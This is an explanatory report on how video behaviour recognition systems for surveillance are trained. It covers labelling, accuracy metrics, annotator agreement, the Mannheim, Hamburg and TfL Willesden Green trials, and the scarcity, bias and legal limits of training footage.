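# Training data for behaviour recognition systems: scarcity, labelling cost, bias, and the use of foundation models

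## How behaviour recognition systems learn from labelled video

A behaviour recognition system is software that labels what people in video are doing, such as hitting or falling. Police forces, transport operators, shops and care providers use it or are trying it out, mostly because they have more cameras than staff to watch them. The software learns from examples rather than from hand-written rules for what a punch looks like. People watch footage and label what happens in it, and a program adjusts itself until its labels match theirs. The footage and the labels together are the training data.

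### What goes in and what comes out

The software divides video from an ordinary surveillance camera into clips, usually 1 to 60 seconds long. For each clip, it outputs a behaviour name with a score, commonly between 0 and 1, and raises an alert when the score passes a preset threshold. Some systems analyse the picture itself, while others first reduce each person to a stick figure, a few joint positions connected by lines, and analyse only how the figure moves.

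Police in Mannheim, in south-western Germany, have used a stick-figure system since December 2018. Markus Müller of the Fraunhofer Society, which develops it, described how it works at a hearing in Berlin's state parliament (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *Wortprotokoll*, 2026). When a figure's movement looks enough like kicking, hitting or choking, an alert in the control room shows the camera's number, and an officer dismisses it or sends a patrol. By August 2026 the software was analysing footage from 59 of Mannheim's 72 police cameras around the clock (Kurz, *10.000 Filme für ein Hallelujah*, 2026). Berlin has since followed with 30 cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy square (Schwarzbeck, *Für die Überwachungs-KI gibt es nie genug Gewalt*, 2026).

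Transport for London began exploring the technology in 2021 at Willesden Green station, where software analysed images from the existing CCTV cameras and alerted staff to incidents as they happened. On trams in Bremen, an on-board computer analyses the camera images. heise online's *Algorithms on Patrol* explains that the system pixelates faces when it sends an image to the control centre. On-board processing limits the available computing power because the computer near the camera is small. *From Skeletons to Semantics* (Sethupathy, Dumka and Schagen, 2026) names delay, privacy and limited computing resources as the constraints on using violence detection in practice.

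A shop might use the same kind of software to flag a customer who slips a bottle into a coat, and a care home might use it to call the night nurse when a resident falls. Fraunhofer had already worked on systems that spot people drowning or having epileptic seizures when the city of Mannheim asked whether it could do the same for assaults, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Mannheim, an automated system reports hugs to the police*.

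In all these cases, a person normally checks the alert before anyone acts on it. Berlin's police law requires this, since an automated analysis may not trigger official measures by itself. People disagree about how much protection this gives. Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin that people who check a machine's output tend to trust it. Müller denied this, saying Mannheim's officers would not put up with being sent to places where nothing is happening. Philipp Knopp, who studied the Hamburg trial of the same software at Chemnitz University of Technology, thought officers were sceptical for now because they know it makes mistakes, but left open whether that would last. None of this is direct evidence. The authorities did not let Knopp's team into the control room, so the team relied on interviews with senior officers.

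### Training, step by step

The usual method is supervised training, which means training on examples that come with the correct answer. An annotator watches each clip and gives it a label, such as "hitting" or "none of these". Developers gather many labelled clips and set some aside, perhaps a fifth, which they don't use until the end of the process.

The program is a neural network, a long series of calculations with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. It turns a clip into one score for each behaviour on its list. Before training, the weights are more or less random, and so are the scores. The network might score a clip of a punch 0.5 for hugging, 0.3 for walking and 0.2 for hitting.

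Next comes a measure of how wrong that was. A common choice is L = −ln p, where p is the score that the network gave to the correct label. With p = 0.2 the error L is about 1.6. With p = 0.9 it would be about 0.1, and with p = 1 it would be zero. Calculus then yields, for every weight w, how much the error would change if that weight changed a little, and the training program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error:

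new w = old w − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here η is a small number that sets the size of each step. A single step improves the predictions very little, so the program repeats the cycle of prediction, error and adjustment over the whole collection many times, until the error stops falling.

After training, the developers test the network on clips they held back, because a large network can memorise its training clips and a perfect score on those proves very little. They also have to keep all clips of the same incident on one side of the split. If ten clips of one brawl are divided between training and testing, the network can pass the test by recognising people's jackets instead of the fighting.

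The training error measures only disagreement with the labels, not danger, intent or legality, so a wrong label changes the weights just as a right one does. The system also cannot recognise a behaviour that is missing from its list. Müller said that the Mannheim software would not react to a man walking through the pedestrian zone with a rifle at the ready, because nobody had trained it on that. Marx objected more fundamentally that the police want to find aggression or criminal intent, and there is no sensor for either. A label can only record how an annotator interpreted the visible movement.

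Training can continue after a system is installed. In a reply published by the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg (*Projekt „Intelligente Videoüberwachung“ in Mannheim kurz vor dem Abschluss*, 2023), the state's interior ministry wrote that the Mannheim software also learns when officers confirm a real alert in their daily work. Oliver Türpe, the Berlin police's chief digital officer, expected a similar process in Berlin, where officers would mark each alert as relevant or not and only those events would go into further training. This feedback can reduce false alarms, but it seems much less able to correct misses, because a fight that triggered no alert never comes back as a labelled example.

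An officer's verdict is also not quite the label that training needs. Knopp reported that officers in Hamburg sorted alerts into relevant to the police, not relevant, and "technically relevant". To use the last category, officers have to judge what the software ought to pick up, whether or not it is police business. Two friends sparring for fun would presumably belong there, because the software should detect their arm movements even though no assault is taking place. Knopp wanted the police to write down definitions of all the categories, without which the counts mean little.

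### Three tasks and the labels they need

So far the task has been to name a clip, which researchers call classification. It needs one label per clip and no more.

Training a system to find when an action starts and ends, a task called temporal localisation, also requires labels for the start and end times. The annotator has to record, for example, that the hitting runs from second 14 to second 18 of a long recording, and for some systems also has to draw a box around the people involved. This work is slower and leads to more disagreement, because two careful annotators can easily differ on when a shove becomes a fight.

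Anomaly detection systems flag anything unusual instead of recognising named behaviours. Developers train the program mainly on ordinary footage, without behaviour labels, and it gives a high score to whatever departs from that footage. Labels are needed mostly for testing, when someone has to mark the real incidents. This approach is attractive because ordinary footage is plentiful. But unusual behaviour is not necessarily dangerous, and the program may well flag a person dancing alone or crossing a square on crutches.

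Public debate conflates classification with anomaly detection. At the Berlin hearing, Knopp described the Hamburg trial as detecting "so-called atypical movements". Müller, who leads the project, answered that he did not know what an atypical movement was and doubted that anyone could define one. He said his team trains the network only on named assaults, which would make it a classification system. Outsiders cannot easily check this. Müller listed three movements, but a local newspaper has mentioned 17 defined activity patterns, and the Mannheim police did not answer Kurz's question about the 17.

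### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose that a system has processed 1,000 clips and that someone has afterwards watched every one of them. The numbers are invented.

| | Fight in the clip | No fight in the clip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| No alert | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all clips that contain the behaviour, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of those 20 clips that the system detects, 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, 16 of 65, or about 25%. The false alarm rate is the share of clips without the behaviour that still trigger an alert, 49 of 980, or 5%.

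The list deliberately leaves out the overall share of correct decisions, because a program that never raises an alert would score 98%, higher than the 94.7% in the table. Recall and the false alarm rate have to be read together, because lowering the alert threshold tends to raise both. Precision depends on the base rate, so it drops as the behaviour gets rarer even if the system stays the same.

People outside the field use these words loosely, and the difference in meaning can be large. Marx cited press reports that Berlin wanted a "false alarm rate" of 25%, and took this to mean that three alerts in four should be real, which in the terms used here is a precision of 75%. A false alarm rate of 25%, as defined here, would produce 245 needless alerts from the 980 harmless clips in the table. The Mannheim police have spoken of a daily error rate in the low double digits, but the figure cannot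 be interpreted because they did not say what it is a percentage of.

Precision is also much easier to measure than recall, because measuring precision only requires checking the alerts, whereas measuring recall requires somebody to watch the footage that triggered none. In Hamburg's three-month trial, Marx counted 1,400 alerts, of which 11 mattered to the police, a precision of under 1%. Knopp gave slightly different figures (one suspected crime, 11 incidents relevant to the police and more than 1,000 alerts with no criminal relevance) and added that the Hamburg police, who collected them, do not consider them very valid. Neither count includes the fights that the software missed. In 2023 the ministry told the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg that the Mannheim system's results were very reliable and robust, but this claim was unsupported, since the same answer said that nobody logged the alerts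 in a standard form that would allow a detailed evaluation.

### Foundation models and vision-language models

The training described above can start from random weights or from a foundation model, which is a large model that its developers train once on broad data and that others reuse for many tasks. A vision-language model is a foundation model trained on images or video together with text, typically pictures and their captions from the web, so that it can relate images to words. Many of these models convert clips and sentences into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a clip of someone falling and the words "a person falls" have similar lists. A developer can continue the training on a modest number of labelled clips from the new task, which is called fine-tuning, or try zero-shot recognition, in which the model uses a description of the behaviour and no labelled examples. Both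 approaches reduce the need for new labels, but the resulting system can inherit gaps and associations in the broad data that the developer of a surveillance product did not choose.

### Where the data falls short

Supervised training needs many examples, and the behaviours that matter most are the ones with too few. Street cameras record thousands of people walking and hardly anyone being choked. The ministry found no public training data for Mannheim and had 136 scripted scenes filmed in 2020; the police have since staged about 2,000 and plan for 10,000. With so few examples, an attack on someone in the square may resemble nothing in the training data, so that no alert goes out and no patrol comes. A network that has seen too few examples to distinguish an embrace from a stranglehold may also report both. AlgorithmWatch found that the Mannheim software was flagging hugs as strangling. Müller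 did not consider this necessarily a fault, since a hug can be unwanted. Some hugs are, but this reasoning would justify an alert for every hug.

Labelling is expensive even when the footage exists. In Mannheim, preparing the filmed scenes delayed the project even though the procedure was partly automated, and the ministry called the continuing training extremely demanding in time and resources. A developer who has to save money will ask for fewer or coarser labels, or rely on a single hurried annotator. If that annotator labels a man pulling a drunk friend to his feet as an attacker, the network learns the error, and a patrol may question the next person who helps a friend up.

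The third problem is that the people and scenes in the data may not resemble those in front of the camera. Marx gave the example of a computer scientist who films a dataset in his own department and ends up with a group that is too white and too male. Berlin's software learned largely from AI-generated video. Heiko Paulheim, a professor of data science in Mannheim, warned in Schwarzbeck's report that video generators may reproduce stereotypes such as the dark-skinned attacker. Some groups then get more needless police checks, or less help when they are attacked.

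Müller replies that a stick figure has no skin colour, sex or origin. This removes one source of bias, at least for systems that analyse only the figure. But the figure still shows posture and movement, and people differ in those too. Police officers told Knopp's team that the alerts in Hamburg had flagged children kicking footballs, people with prams and people lying on the ground, most of whom on that square are homeless. Knopp said there was so far no information at all about the risk for people with disabilities.

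## Deciding which behaviours to label

Developers define the behaviours a system should recognise before anyone films or labels a clip. A child kicking a football and a man kicking somebody on the ground make similar leg movements, and these definitions partly determine whether the system raises an alert for both. The list of behaviours also largely determines how much footage developers will need, since each behaviour needs its own examples.

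### Writing a category down

Most categories start as a request, such as "tell us when someone is aggressive", which two annotators would apply differently. Developers therefore turn the request into a written definition. NIST, the US standards institute, tests software that finds activities in video. Its *ActEV SDL Evaluation Plan* defines each activity by four elements, including a name, a description and a rule for when the activity begins.

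The rules can become very detailed. Kitware's *DIVA Annotation Definitions for MEVA Data* (2020), an annotators' manual for the video collection that NIST uses, covers 37 activities. A person has to look at a document for five uninterrupted seconds before it counts as reading. Texting takes two seconds, so that checking the time on a phone does not count. Picking up an object counts only if the object is at least as big as a coffee cup, and phones, money and gloves are explicitly excluded. These rules reduce disagreement among annotators, but they also limit what a network can learn. Someone who picks up a phone from a café table is treated in this data as not picking anything up, so a network cannot learn that distinction from these labels, however long it trains.

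Researchers differ on how finely to divide behaviour. In *AVA*, Gu, Sun and colleagues (2017) labelled people in films with 80 short actions, such as standing or holding. They reasoned that brief actions have a clear visual appearance, whereas people describe longer behaviour by its goals. They kept the list short by leaving out the object, so "hold" covers holding anything. *What Actions are Needed for Understanding Human Actions in Videos?* (2017) supports naming the object. In its tests, people found verbs more ambiguous than objects, and "take" means little without an object such as "medication" or "shoes". The label "take" would not help a shop detect theft, because every customer takes things. "Puts an unpaid item inside a coat" would be much more useful, but far fewer clips will match it.

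A broad category also needs a lot of data, because it covers many different behaviours. Aggression includes shoving, spitting and cornering someone, and a network needs examples of each. Suppose a developer has 600 clips of aggression, split evenly among 12 kinds. That leaves 50 clips of each kind, and if half of those were filmed at night, only 25 for each kind in each light. A narrow category such as "arm raised above the head" needs fewer clips because they resemble one another, but it also covers much less. Labelling everything that happens does not solve the problem either. Gu and colleagues did this and ended up with far more examples of sitting and standing than of any more notable action.

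Some newer systems accept a written definition at the time of use, which should make the original list less binding. In *Language-guided Open-world Video Anomaly Detection under Weak Supervision*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) assume that the correct label depends on both the video and the definition, so a new definition can change a clip's label. Their system, LaGoVAD, takes the definition as an input.

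Song and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking Open-World Video Anomaly Detection*, tested whether the definition given to a system affects its scores. They named one kind of incident, such as a shooting, and measured how often frames of that incident scored higher than frames of other incidents. Guessing gives 50%. On XD-Violence, a test collection drawn mostly from films and online videos, LaGoVAD reached 41% and VadCLIP, which builds on the vision-language model CLIP, reached 61%. General vision-language models did better, with 71% for InternVL3 8B and 67% for Qwen3-VL 8B, and Song and Lee's own method reached 87%. But in 43 unedited videos that each contained several kinds of incident, the general models showed practically no gain when given the right incident instead of a wrong one. Wording a definition carefully helps little if the system's scores barely change with it. Ordinary accuracy tests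 can miss this problem, because a system that flags every kind of incident still does well on them.

### What a camera can show

Some behaviours are fully visible. An annotator who sees a person lying on a station floor needs no further information to label the clip "person on floor". The same is broadly true of people and objects on the rails, which Transport for London (TfL) has since tried to detect at Custom House station, according to ActonW3's *TfL Plans Use of AI to Identify Risks on Platforms*. These labels are either right or wrong, although they don't show whether anybody needs help.

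Other behaviours depend on facts the video does not show. Tailgating means following another passenger through a ticket gate before it closes. The camera shows two people and one opening of the gate, but not whether the second person needed a ticket. Even simple actions can have this problem. NIST's *TRECVid 2009 Event Annotation Guidelines* (2009) include an event for putting an object down. A wheeled suitcase is already on the ground, so letting go of its handle counts only if the person intends to leave it there, and the annotator has to guess that intention.

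Aggression, suspicion and emotion are states of a person, and annotators infer them from whatever evidence they have. Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke (2026), in *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?*, asked two annotators which clips from XD-Violence a security operator would need to look at, and what evidence had persuaded them. One relied on sound in 82% of the clips that needed review, the other in 94%. Film soundtracks probably inflate these figures. Still, if annotators listen while they label and the system receives only silent video, as it would from TfL's station cameras, which have no microphones, some of the labels will rest on evidence that the system never receives.

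### The trial at Willesden Green

TfL's trial at Willesden Green ran from October 2022 to the end of September 2023 and included behaviours of all these kinds. *Smart Stations*, TfL's review of the trial, describes how 77 possible uses were narrowed to 33 of high or medium priority and then, after discussions with station staff and specialists, to 11. Most of the 11 had several triggers, or conditions that set off an alert, such as someone sitting on a bench for more than 10 minutes.

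TfL wanted to detect acts of aggression but gave up. Its slides cite "insufficient training data", and part of the explanation is blacked out in the published version. TfL used "arms raised" instead, which it described as common behaviour linked to aggression.

Before launching each trigger, the team and station staff acted out the behaviour, in some cases over many days, to give the software examples and then to test it. In one performance, a colleague walked down the stairs and fell. In another, a police firearms officer carried a machete and a handgun around the station while it was closed. The software recorded these performances as alerts, and TfL included them in its published figures without saying how many there were.

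| Trigger | Alerts, including simulations |
|---|---|
| Fare evasion (from November 2022) | over 26,000 |
| Unauthorised access | just over 7,000 |
| Person with a pram | 4,276 |
| Over the yellow line for more than 30 seconds | 2,194 |
| On a bench for more than 10 minutes | 1,953 |
| Unfolded bikes and e-scooters | 644 |
| Loitering in a safeguarding area | 433 |
| Excessive luggage | 226 |
| Stranded customer | 127 |
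| Unattended item | 76 |
| Arms raised | 66 |
| Wheelchair | 59 |
| Leaning over the platform edge | 39 |
| Loitering in the ticket hall | 20 |
| Weapon | 6 |
| Smoking or vaping | 4 |

The whole trial produced over 44,000 alerts. Supervisors received over 19,000 of them, an average of 55 a day. About 25,000 were recorded for statistics without anyone seeing them.

Nobody reported a weapon at the station, so the six weapon alerts presumably all came from the simulations. Nobody reported workplace violence either, so the 66 alerts for raised arms include no known attack on staff, and the trial could not show whether the software would have detected one.

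TfL did better with fare evasion because it was common enough. The team watched several hours of recordings to find evaders the software had missed, then used these examples to train it further. The number of alerts rose sharply. The team then noticed a spike at the times when children travel to and from school. Parents and children were going through the gates together, which met the definition of tailgating but was not what TfL wanted to detect. The team marked these alerts as invalid and set the software to ignore anyone shorter than the gate. This seems a sensible fix, but height is only a rough guide to age. A tall ten-year-old can still set off an alert, and an adult who ducks behind another passenger may no longer do so.

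TfL switched off the bike and scooter triggers after several months of false alerts, because the software could not distinguish an unfolded folding bike from an ordinary one, or an e-scooter from a child's scooter.

Other triggers worked exactly as defined but still annoyed the staff. TfL described the litter detector as very accurate, but disabled it because it found so many newspapers and paper cups. The software also correctly reported train operators walking through a platform gate whenever a train terminated at the station, so TfL stopped monitoring that gate.

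Staff marked only 1% of alerts as invalid, but TfL counted an alert as invalid only if the software had misidentified the behaviour as written in the requirements. An alert for a passenger waving to a friend would presumably count as valid, with no action required, because the passenger had raised an arm. The 1% figure is also hard to reconcile with the bikes and scooters, which alone made up about 3% of the alerts sent to supervisors.

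### Measuring whether annotators agree

Developers can find out fairly cheaply whether a definition works by giving the same clips to two annotators. The simplest measure is the share of clips on which they agree. For rare behaviours this share is misleading, because two people who nearly always answer "no" will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)

Here po is the observed agreement, and pe is the agreement expected if each annotator answered "yes" at random but at their own observed rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

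Suppose two annotators watch the same 1,000 clips and each marks 50 as suspicious, including 25 that both mark. They agree on those 25 and on the 925 that neither marked, so po = 0.95. By chance, both would mark 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of the clips as suspicious and 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 as not suspicious, so pe = 0.905. Kappa is then 0.045 / 0.095, or about 0.47.

The two annotators thus agreed on 95% of clips even though each rejected half of the clips the other had labelled suspicious. A network that copied the first annotator perfectly would have 50% recall and 50% precision when tested on the second annotator's labels. Training it on more footage labelled by the first annotator would not improve these scores.

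Kappa also depends on how common the behaviour is. If each annotator had marked 500 clips, with 475 in common, they would again agree on 95% of clips, but kappa would be 0.90. A high kappa on footage with a lot of violence is therefore weak evidence that kappa would be high at a station where violence is rare.

Mokhtari and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.93 for their two annotators, who gave the same answer on 29 of 30 clips. The annotators worked from written definitions of "yes", "no" and "unsure", which probably helped. But 21 of the 30 clips came from the violent classes, and Mokhtari and colleagues caution that most clips were clear-cut. Both annotators were unsure about a clip of threatening stares, and they disagreed about a clip of motorcyclists closing in on a car. Both clips required them to judge what somebody might be about to do.

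A similar gap appears in *The YLI-MED Corpus* (2015), a collection of videos sorted by event. Its annotators agreed fully on 92.7% of the videos that showed the event but on only 17.4% of the near misses. Part of this difference probably comes from the sorting itself, because a video that divides annotators is more likely to be classed as a near miss. But real surveillance footage contains many near misses, and an alert system has to decide about those too.

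People also disagree about when an action starts and ends. In *Diagnosing Error in Temporal Action Detectors* (2018), 168 crowd workers re-marked these times for actions that someone had already identified, and their agreement score was only 64.1%.

Developers usually resolve disagreement by vote. Gu and colleagues kept a label if at least two of three annotators had verified it. This costs more than using one annotator and catches careless mistakes, but it hides which labels were contested. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, argue for keeping the individual answers because differences can reflect reasonable interpretations instead of errors. They had six people mark events in each of 30 surveillance-style videos as normal or abnormal. An alert system still has to alert or stay silent, so somebody must eventually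 choose a label. But developers can use the individual answers to find the categories that annotators disagree about, ideally before the rest of the footage has been labelled.

Annotators can agree on a label and still be wrong. For example, two annotators who share a prejudice about young men in hoods will agree closely on who looks suspicious.

### Categories without a visible answer

Some critics think a category like suspicion can't be labelled reliably, however it is defined and whoever labels it, because a clip doesn't show whether the person was planning a theft. Marx raised a similar objection in Berlin. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues raised it about facial expressions, arguing that a scowl is a poor guide to anger because angry people often don't scowl and people often scowl for other reasons. This is a practical question on Britain's railways. The Week's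 *How AI is used in UK train stations* discusses the dangers of "emotional AI" in connection with trials by Network Rail, which runs the country's rail infrastructure.

One option is to stop requiring a single correct label. *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops* (Golazizian, Rahmati and colleagues, 2026) treats respect in police body-camera footage as subjective and models community perspectives on it. A label can then record that certain people found an officer disrespectful, rather than what the officer felt, and researchers can check it by asking those people.

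The more common reply is to define the category by what the camera shows. Müller takes this approach to Mannheim, and Kitware's manual does the same for telephone calls, where annotators mark "talks on phone" whenever someone puts a hand to the side of the head, with or without a phone in it. Annotators can probably apply that rule consistently, but they will also mark a man who is scratching his ear. The label is accurate as a record of a hand at the head, and is wrong only if someone takes its name literally.

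"Arms raised" is also a proxy category, a visible movement that stands in for something the camera cannot show. Two annotators would presumably agree on whether a person's arms are up, and staff can act out the gesture as often as developers need. But TfL wanted to detect aggression, and nobody has shown how closely the gesture is connected to it. The journalist James O'Malley, in *Test tube*, called the substitution a clever workaround, but his example was a person raising their hands in surrender, who would more likely be the victim. He also reported false alerts from people who had just put their arms in the air. Techdirt's *Transport For London Adds AI To Its Cameras To Bust Fare Jumpers* objects that the gesture may express frustration or be an attempt to catch someone's eye in a crowd. An attacker can also kick someone, spit at them or pin them against a wall without anybody raising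 their arms.

To judge the proxy, TfL would have needed to know the share of assaults in which somebody raises their arms and the share of raised arms that accompany an assault. It published neither figure, and could hardly have measured them in a year without reported violence against staff. The trigger nevertheless appears in the list of alert counts as "Arms raised, acts of aggression". With the narrow definition, the annotator no longer has to guess whether someone is being aggressive, but the supervisor who receives the alert still does.

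Some proxies may still be acceptable. TfL set the time limits for its safeguarding triggers with its own specialists, and some of the limits reflect behaviour seen before earlier suicide attempts. More than 300 alerts led to an extra announcement asking passengers to stand behind the yellow line, which does almost no harm to a passenger flagged by mistake. A proxy used to send police officers to somebody needs much stronger evidence.

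The best reason to label "arms raised" is that a threatened employee who cannot reach a radio could raise both arms to alert the supervisor, a use TfL mentions only briefly. Staff would have agreed on the gesture's meaning, so no one would have to infer aggression from it, and acting it out would be a fair test of the software. The alarm would still depend on somebody looking at the screen. Using the dashboard was voluntary, staff acknowledged 63% of the alerts in the crime and anti-social behaviour group, and some supervisors responded to alerts hours or days later.

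## Collecting footage of rare behaviour

Once developers have defined a behaviour, they need clips of it. Even when a station's cameras record all day, the minutes a developer needs are few and hard to find, and the owner of the footage often can't share them. At Willesden Green station, staff acted out the behaviours instead.

### How much video a thousand fights would take

Suppose that a street camera records one fight every 500 hours, or about one every three weeks. The rate is invented. A developer who wants 1,000 fights then needs

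1,000 fights × 500 camera-hours per fight = 500,000 camera-hours

A single camera would take 57 years to record that much. The 59 cameras that Mannheim's software analyses would take just under a year. Somebody would then have to find the fights in the footage, and a person watching at normal speed for 1,600 hours a year would need more than 300 years. Records of emergency calls would shorten the search a great deal, but they would lead only to reported fights.

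Collecting examples of a particular kind of fight requires even more footage. If one fight in 50 involves choking, the 500,000 hours contain 20 examples of it, and 1,000 examples would require 25 million hours.

Whether a developer needs 1,000 examples depends on the task. In *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset*, Smaira, Carreira and colleagues (2020) trained a network from random weights to distinguish 700 actions in Kinetics, a large collection of ten-second YouTube clips. With 100 examples of each action, the network's first answer was right for 38.8% of the validation clips. This rose to 48.6% with 200 examples and 58.1% with 600. A fight detector has far fewer behaviours to tell apart and can start from a foundation model, so it may need fewer examples, but the first few hundred probably still matter a lot.

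How often events appear in footage depends heavily on which events are counted. *A Day on Campus* (Mantini, Li and Shah, 2020) found 721 instances of 25 event types in 24 hours of video from one camera, or about 30 an hour. Events that frequent on a university campus are presumably minor. *Semi-Supervised First-Person Activity Recognition in Body-Worn Video* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) studied a hundred videos from the body cameras of Los Angeles police officers. Most of the footage showed officers standing still, walking or sitting in a vehicle. Only two videos showed an officer riding a motorcycle. Other activities, such as running after a suspect, happened more often but were so brief that they added little footage.

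### Footage that developers cannot use

Police video shows identifiable people, so Chen and colleagues also had to follow strict data security rules, which made labelling even slower. They analysed only patterns of motion, because features computed from the picture itself might have allowed someone to reconstruct the original frames.

In the European Union, video of a recognisable person is personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation. A shop that films its customers to prevent theft therefore needs a legal basis for passing the recordings to a software developer. It can hardly ask the customers for consent, since it doesn't know who most of them are. The regulation makes some allowance for scientific research, but a recording of an assault is difficult to share under any rules because it shows a victim and may be evidence in a trial.

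Hiring the people in the video avoids much of this. In *MEVA*, Corona, Osterdahl and colleagues (2020) describe how they did this for the collection that NIST uses in its tests. An ethics board oversaw the filming. Participants received the consent form in advance, attended a briefing and saw a sample licence that lets anyone, including companies, reuse the video. The team filmed on a closed site to keep bystanders out of the footage. They warn that missing consent or ethics review can make a dataset unusable after its makers have paid for it. Their comparison of earlier collections lists one, the ten-hour Duke MTMC dataset, as "retracted".

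Even footage of consenting people isn't always available to other researchers. Schneider, Marinov and colleagues (2025), in *OmniFall*, merged eight public datasets of staged falls but had to leave out four more for lack of a licence or permission. One of the four, FallFree, shows people who walk with canes, the kind of people a care home would want the software to recognise. Other owners restrict how their footage may be used. *An Analysis Focused on Womens Safety* (2026) introduced ExtrAnom, a collection of surveillance videos of crimes against women, which is available on request and for research only.

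Collections of web video also lose clips over time. Google distributes Kinetics as a list of YouTube addresses, so a clip disappears from the collection when its uploader deletes it or makes it private. By October 2020, about three and a half years after the first release, 11% of the original training clips, or about 26,000, were gone. Two teams that download the collection in different years therefore train on different data, and their results are not strictly comparable. Researchers can avoid this problem by using archived copies, as *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (2022) did, but these copies keep videos in use after their uploaders have taken them down.

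### Videos from the web

Developers still turn to the web first because it has many clips of different people in different places. *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (2017) describes the first edition of Kinetics, which covers 400 actions in 306,245 clips, each from a different video. The 2020 edition covers 700 actions, with at least 700 clips of each.

What people choose to upload skews the collection. For the 2020 edition, Smaira and colleagues searched for more clips of the 123 rarest actions. They kept 38% of the candidate clips for stacking dice, 5% for chasing and 2% for coughing. People film dice tricks to show them off, but hardly anyone uploads a cough. The rate for punching was 31%, but the category is "punching person (boxing)", and boxing differs from other fights in having gloves and a ring. The collection is also geographically uneven, with 56.6% of the videos uploaded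 from North America and 1.0% from Africa.

Surveillance researchers have therefore looked for web videos that came from security cameras. For *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos*, Sultani, Chen and Shah (2018) searched YouTube and LiveLeak in several languages for 13 kinds of incident. They rejected pranks, news reports, compilations, edited videos and hand-held footage. Their dataset, UCF-Crime, which researchers still use for training and testing, has 950 videos of incidents and 950 of ordinary activity, 128 hours in total.

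Sultani and colleagues also discarded videos in which the incident was unclear, which makes the labels more reliable but removes the cases that would be hardest for a real system. Of the 950 videos, only 50 show fighting and 50 show shoplifting. The fighting videos are split into 45 for training and 5 for testing, so missing one test fight lowers a system's recall on fights by 20 percentage points.

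XD-Violence is larger because it includes more kinds of video. In *Not only Look, but also Listen*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2020) collected 4,754 videos, 217 hours in total, from 91 films and from YouTube, including sport, games and cartoons. About half contain violence. They added peaceful videos with the same kinds of background as the violent ones so that a network could not succeed by recognising the setting. But film footage differs from that of a camera on a station ceiling, because directors choose camera positions for visual effect and cut between angles.

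*Thinking with Cameras* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces CCTV-Anomaly, the largest recent collection, with 14,133 videos of 10 kinds of event. The videos come from older public datasets and newly collected surveillance footage.

### Actors and volunteers

With acted footage, developers can choose the behaviour, the number of repetitions and the camera angles, and they know in advance what each clip should show. For *NTU RGB+D* (2016), Shahroudy, Liu and colleagues recorded 40 people performing 60 actions, including two-person and health-related ones, with a camera that also measures depth. *NTU RGB+D 120* (2019) extended this to 120 actions and more than 114,000 clips. That is about 950 clips per action, close to the hypothetical target of 1,000 fights. However, the clips show only 106 people, whereas 950 street fights would involve well over a thousand.

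MEVA aimed for something closer to real surveillance. About 100 hired actors spent three weeks at an Indiana National Guard training site with roads, buildings and working cafés, while 38 cameras recorded over 9,300 hours of video. Corona and colleagues first gave each actor detailed instructions, but the actors concentrated on being in the right place at the right time and stopped behaving naturally. It worked better to instruct squads of five to eight people, each with a leader who assigned the roles. Ordinary actions such as opening doors then happened often enough without a script, but the team had to script theft. Corona and colleagues class only two of the 37 activities as threats, stealing an object and abandoning a package.

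A scripted theft probably differs from a real one in the movement the system has to detect. A thief tries to hide that movement from staff and cameras, while an actor demonstrating a theft has good reason to make it visible. In a staged fight, the performers have agreed not to injure each other, so they pull their punches, and the victim may react before a punch arrives because he knows it is coming. Bystanders in a staged scene know that nobody needs help. A network can learn any of these patterns and then miss a real fight in which two people grab each other without a clean swing.

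The differences between staged and real behaviour are better documented for falls. According to *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (2026), which tested fall screening on thermal video, older people's real falls are slower and more varied than staged ones and often happen at night, beside furniture or in bathrooms. The performers in its laboratory recordings were much younger and had to get up within seconds. The model judged several of these staged falls to be deliberate.

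Volunteers who film their own lives don't have to act. For *Ego4D* (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2021), 931 people in nine countries wore head-mounted cameras for hours at a time and recorded 3,670 hours of cooking, carpentry, shopping and other daily activities. Participants could withdraw at any time and review and cut their own video. The research teams avoided sensitive places and activities, and generally blurred faces in public.

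This approach captures natural movement with consent, but almost guarantees that the rarest behaviours are missing. Few volunteers will film themselves stealing, for example, and the rules would exclude such footage. Grauman and colleagues add that most participants lived in cities or college towns and that the pandemic kept many of them at home. The footage is also less useful for surveillance because a head-mounted camera mostly shows the wearer's hands and surroundings, while a ceiling camera shows whole bodies from above.

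### Computer-generated people

Generated video needs no real people, so nobody has to be hurt or give consent. In *GTA-Crime*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025) used the video game Grand Theft Auto 5 to stage stabbings and shootings in front of virtual security cameras. Because their program starts each attack, it records exactly when the attack begins and ends. The collection has 532 videos, each 13 seconds long, and 270 of them are violent.

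Newer collections use AI video generators, which produce a clip from a written description. *Pistachio* (2025) argues that web collections over-represent incidents that attract attention online, whereas a developer can generate every category in equal numbers. Schneider and colleagues generated 12,000 falls and other actions with the model Wan 2.2, varying age, ethnicity, body type, setting and camera position. At first, many of the people smiled as they fell, so the team asked for startled or panicked faces. If nobody had noticed, a network might have learned to treat smiling as a sign of falling.

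*AnomalyCraft-700K* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same generator to make 40,100 clips of 29 kinds of incident and of harmless scenes that resemble them. In one harmless scene, someone puts goods into a bag under staff supervision, which looks like shoplifting. Such lookalikes are valuable because Sultani and colleagues' rules removed many of them from UCF-Crime. A model and human reviewers checked the clips against their descriptions, and the team discarded 18% of the clips from the first round.

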